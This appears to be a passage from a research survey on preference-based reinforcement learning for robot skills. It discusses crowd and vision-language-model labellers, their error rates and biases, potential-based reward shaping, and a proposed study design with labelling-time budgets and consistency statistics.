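Authors make unusually good labellers because they know what the reward model can observe, what the agent should learn and which mistakes would confuse it. Larger crowds bring other difficulties. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses computed labels in its main experiments and also tests crowd-sourced ones. It suggests that a crowd's answers may contain several distinct preferences, which its algorithms may fail to capture, and leaves learning from several labellers to future work.

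Tests from 2025 with outside participants mostly measured which questions people can answer. In one, five people compared postures for Kadokawa's team. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have had non-experts teach skills to a real robot through preferences.

### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model can compare two images and pick the one closer to a written goal. This is cheaper than asking a person and needs no access to the simulator's hidden state. *VLM-AR3L* (2026) measured how often such models agree with computed labels, using 100 pairs of images per task. Gemini-2.0-Flash was right more than 70% of the time on every task, while GPT-4.1-nano did noticeably worse on most. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small open model, reached 90% on two Minecraft tasks. All of these models are old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what current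 models can do.

An error rate approaching 30% is about three times that of B-Pref's mistake teacher, which already caused trouble. The errors are also less random. Müller and Kudenko (2026), in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, used small vision language models on Meta-World and the kitchen, and the labels were mostly better than chance but strongly biased towards the second image. Asking about each pair in both orders would reveal this bias but double the number of queries.

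Müller and Kudenko limit the harm from wrong labels by keeping the true reward of 1 for reaching the goal. They fit a reward model r to the labels and turn it into a potential,

Φ(s) = 0.9 / ( 1 + exp(−r(s)) )

with Φ = 0 in states that end the episode. The agent then receives γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on top of the true reward. If a step raises the potential from 0.5 to 0.6, the bonus at γ = 0.99 is 0.594 − 0.5 = 0.094. Because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, bad labels can slow learning but cannot change which behaviour is best.

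The same protection also prevents good labels from changing which behaviour is best, so the method cannot teach the arm to lift the kettle if shoving it earns the true reward sooner. The method also needs a program that detects success, so it is a way to speed up learning when the reward function is known.

*VLP* (2025) trains a model specifically to compare videos of robot manipulation. Its training preferences are based on how well the robot performs the task in each video and whether the video matches the instruction, so no one has to compare the videos by hand. But these preferences reflect a general idea of doing the task well, not one person's objection to how the arm moves.

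Some questions should still go to people. Kadokawa and colleagues found that vision-language models tend to be overconfident, whereas their human participants often answered "can't decide" when two clips were close. *Preference VLM* sends questions to people when the vision-language model and the reward model disagree strongly, which is safer than relying on the vision-language model's confidence. But if both models make the same mistake, they will agree, and no person will check the answer.

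### A more informative test

A better test would use recordings in which every movement is competent but some are unwanted. Half the operators could lift the kettle and half could shove it, with equal success, so the agent would need the labels to learn which behaviour people want.

The labellers should be independent people who know the task but not the algorithm, for example 20 adults given a one-sentence description of what the robot should do. Each would train both a skill-based agent and an ordinary PbRL agent, and half would train the skill-based agent first. If the skill-based agent did better for 15 of the 20, a split at least that uneven in either direction would occur by chance only about 4% of the time.

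Both methods should get the same total labelling time, including the time spent on recordings. Suppose labelling 120 recordings takes 20 minutes and the skill-based agent then gets 20 minutes of comparisons per task, or 300 comparisons at four seconds each.

| Tasks | Total time | Skill-based comparisons per task | Ordinary comparisons per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 300 | 600 |
| 6 | 140 minutes | 300 | 350 |

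Ordinary PbRL gets twice as many comparisons when there is only one task, but the effort of labelling the recordings is nearly negligible when there are six. Testing both cases would show how many tasks are needed before the extraction labels save as much effort as they take.

The ordinary agent should have the same recordings and a prior over single actions, so that it does not do worse simply because it has less data. A third agent should follow the skill prior without a task reward, to identify tasks that can be solved without comparisons. People who did none of the labelling should judge whether the trained agents succeed and how the arm moves.

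The researchers should also repeat some questions to the same person and put some to everyone. If a person gives the intended answer with probability q each time, independently, two answers to the same question agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

At q = 0.9, people would agree with their own earlier answers 82% of the time. If they are that consistent but agree with one another only 60% of the time, random mistakes cannot explain the gap. The people want different things from the robot, and averaging their answers into one reward would hide that.
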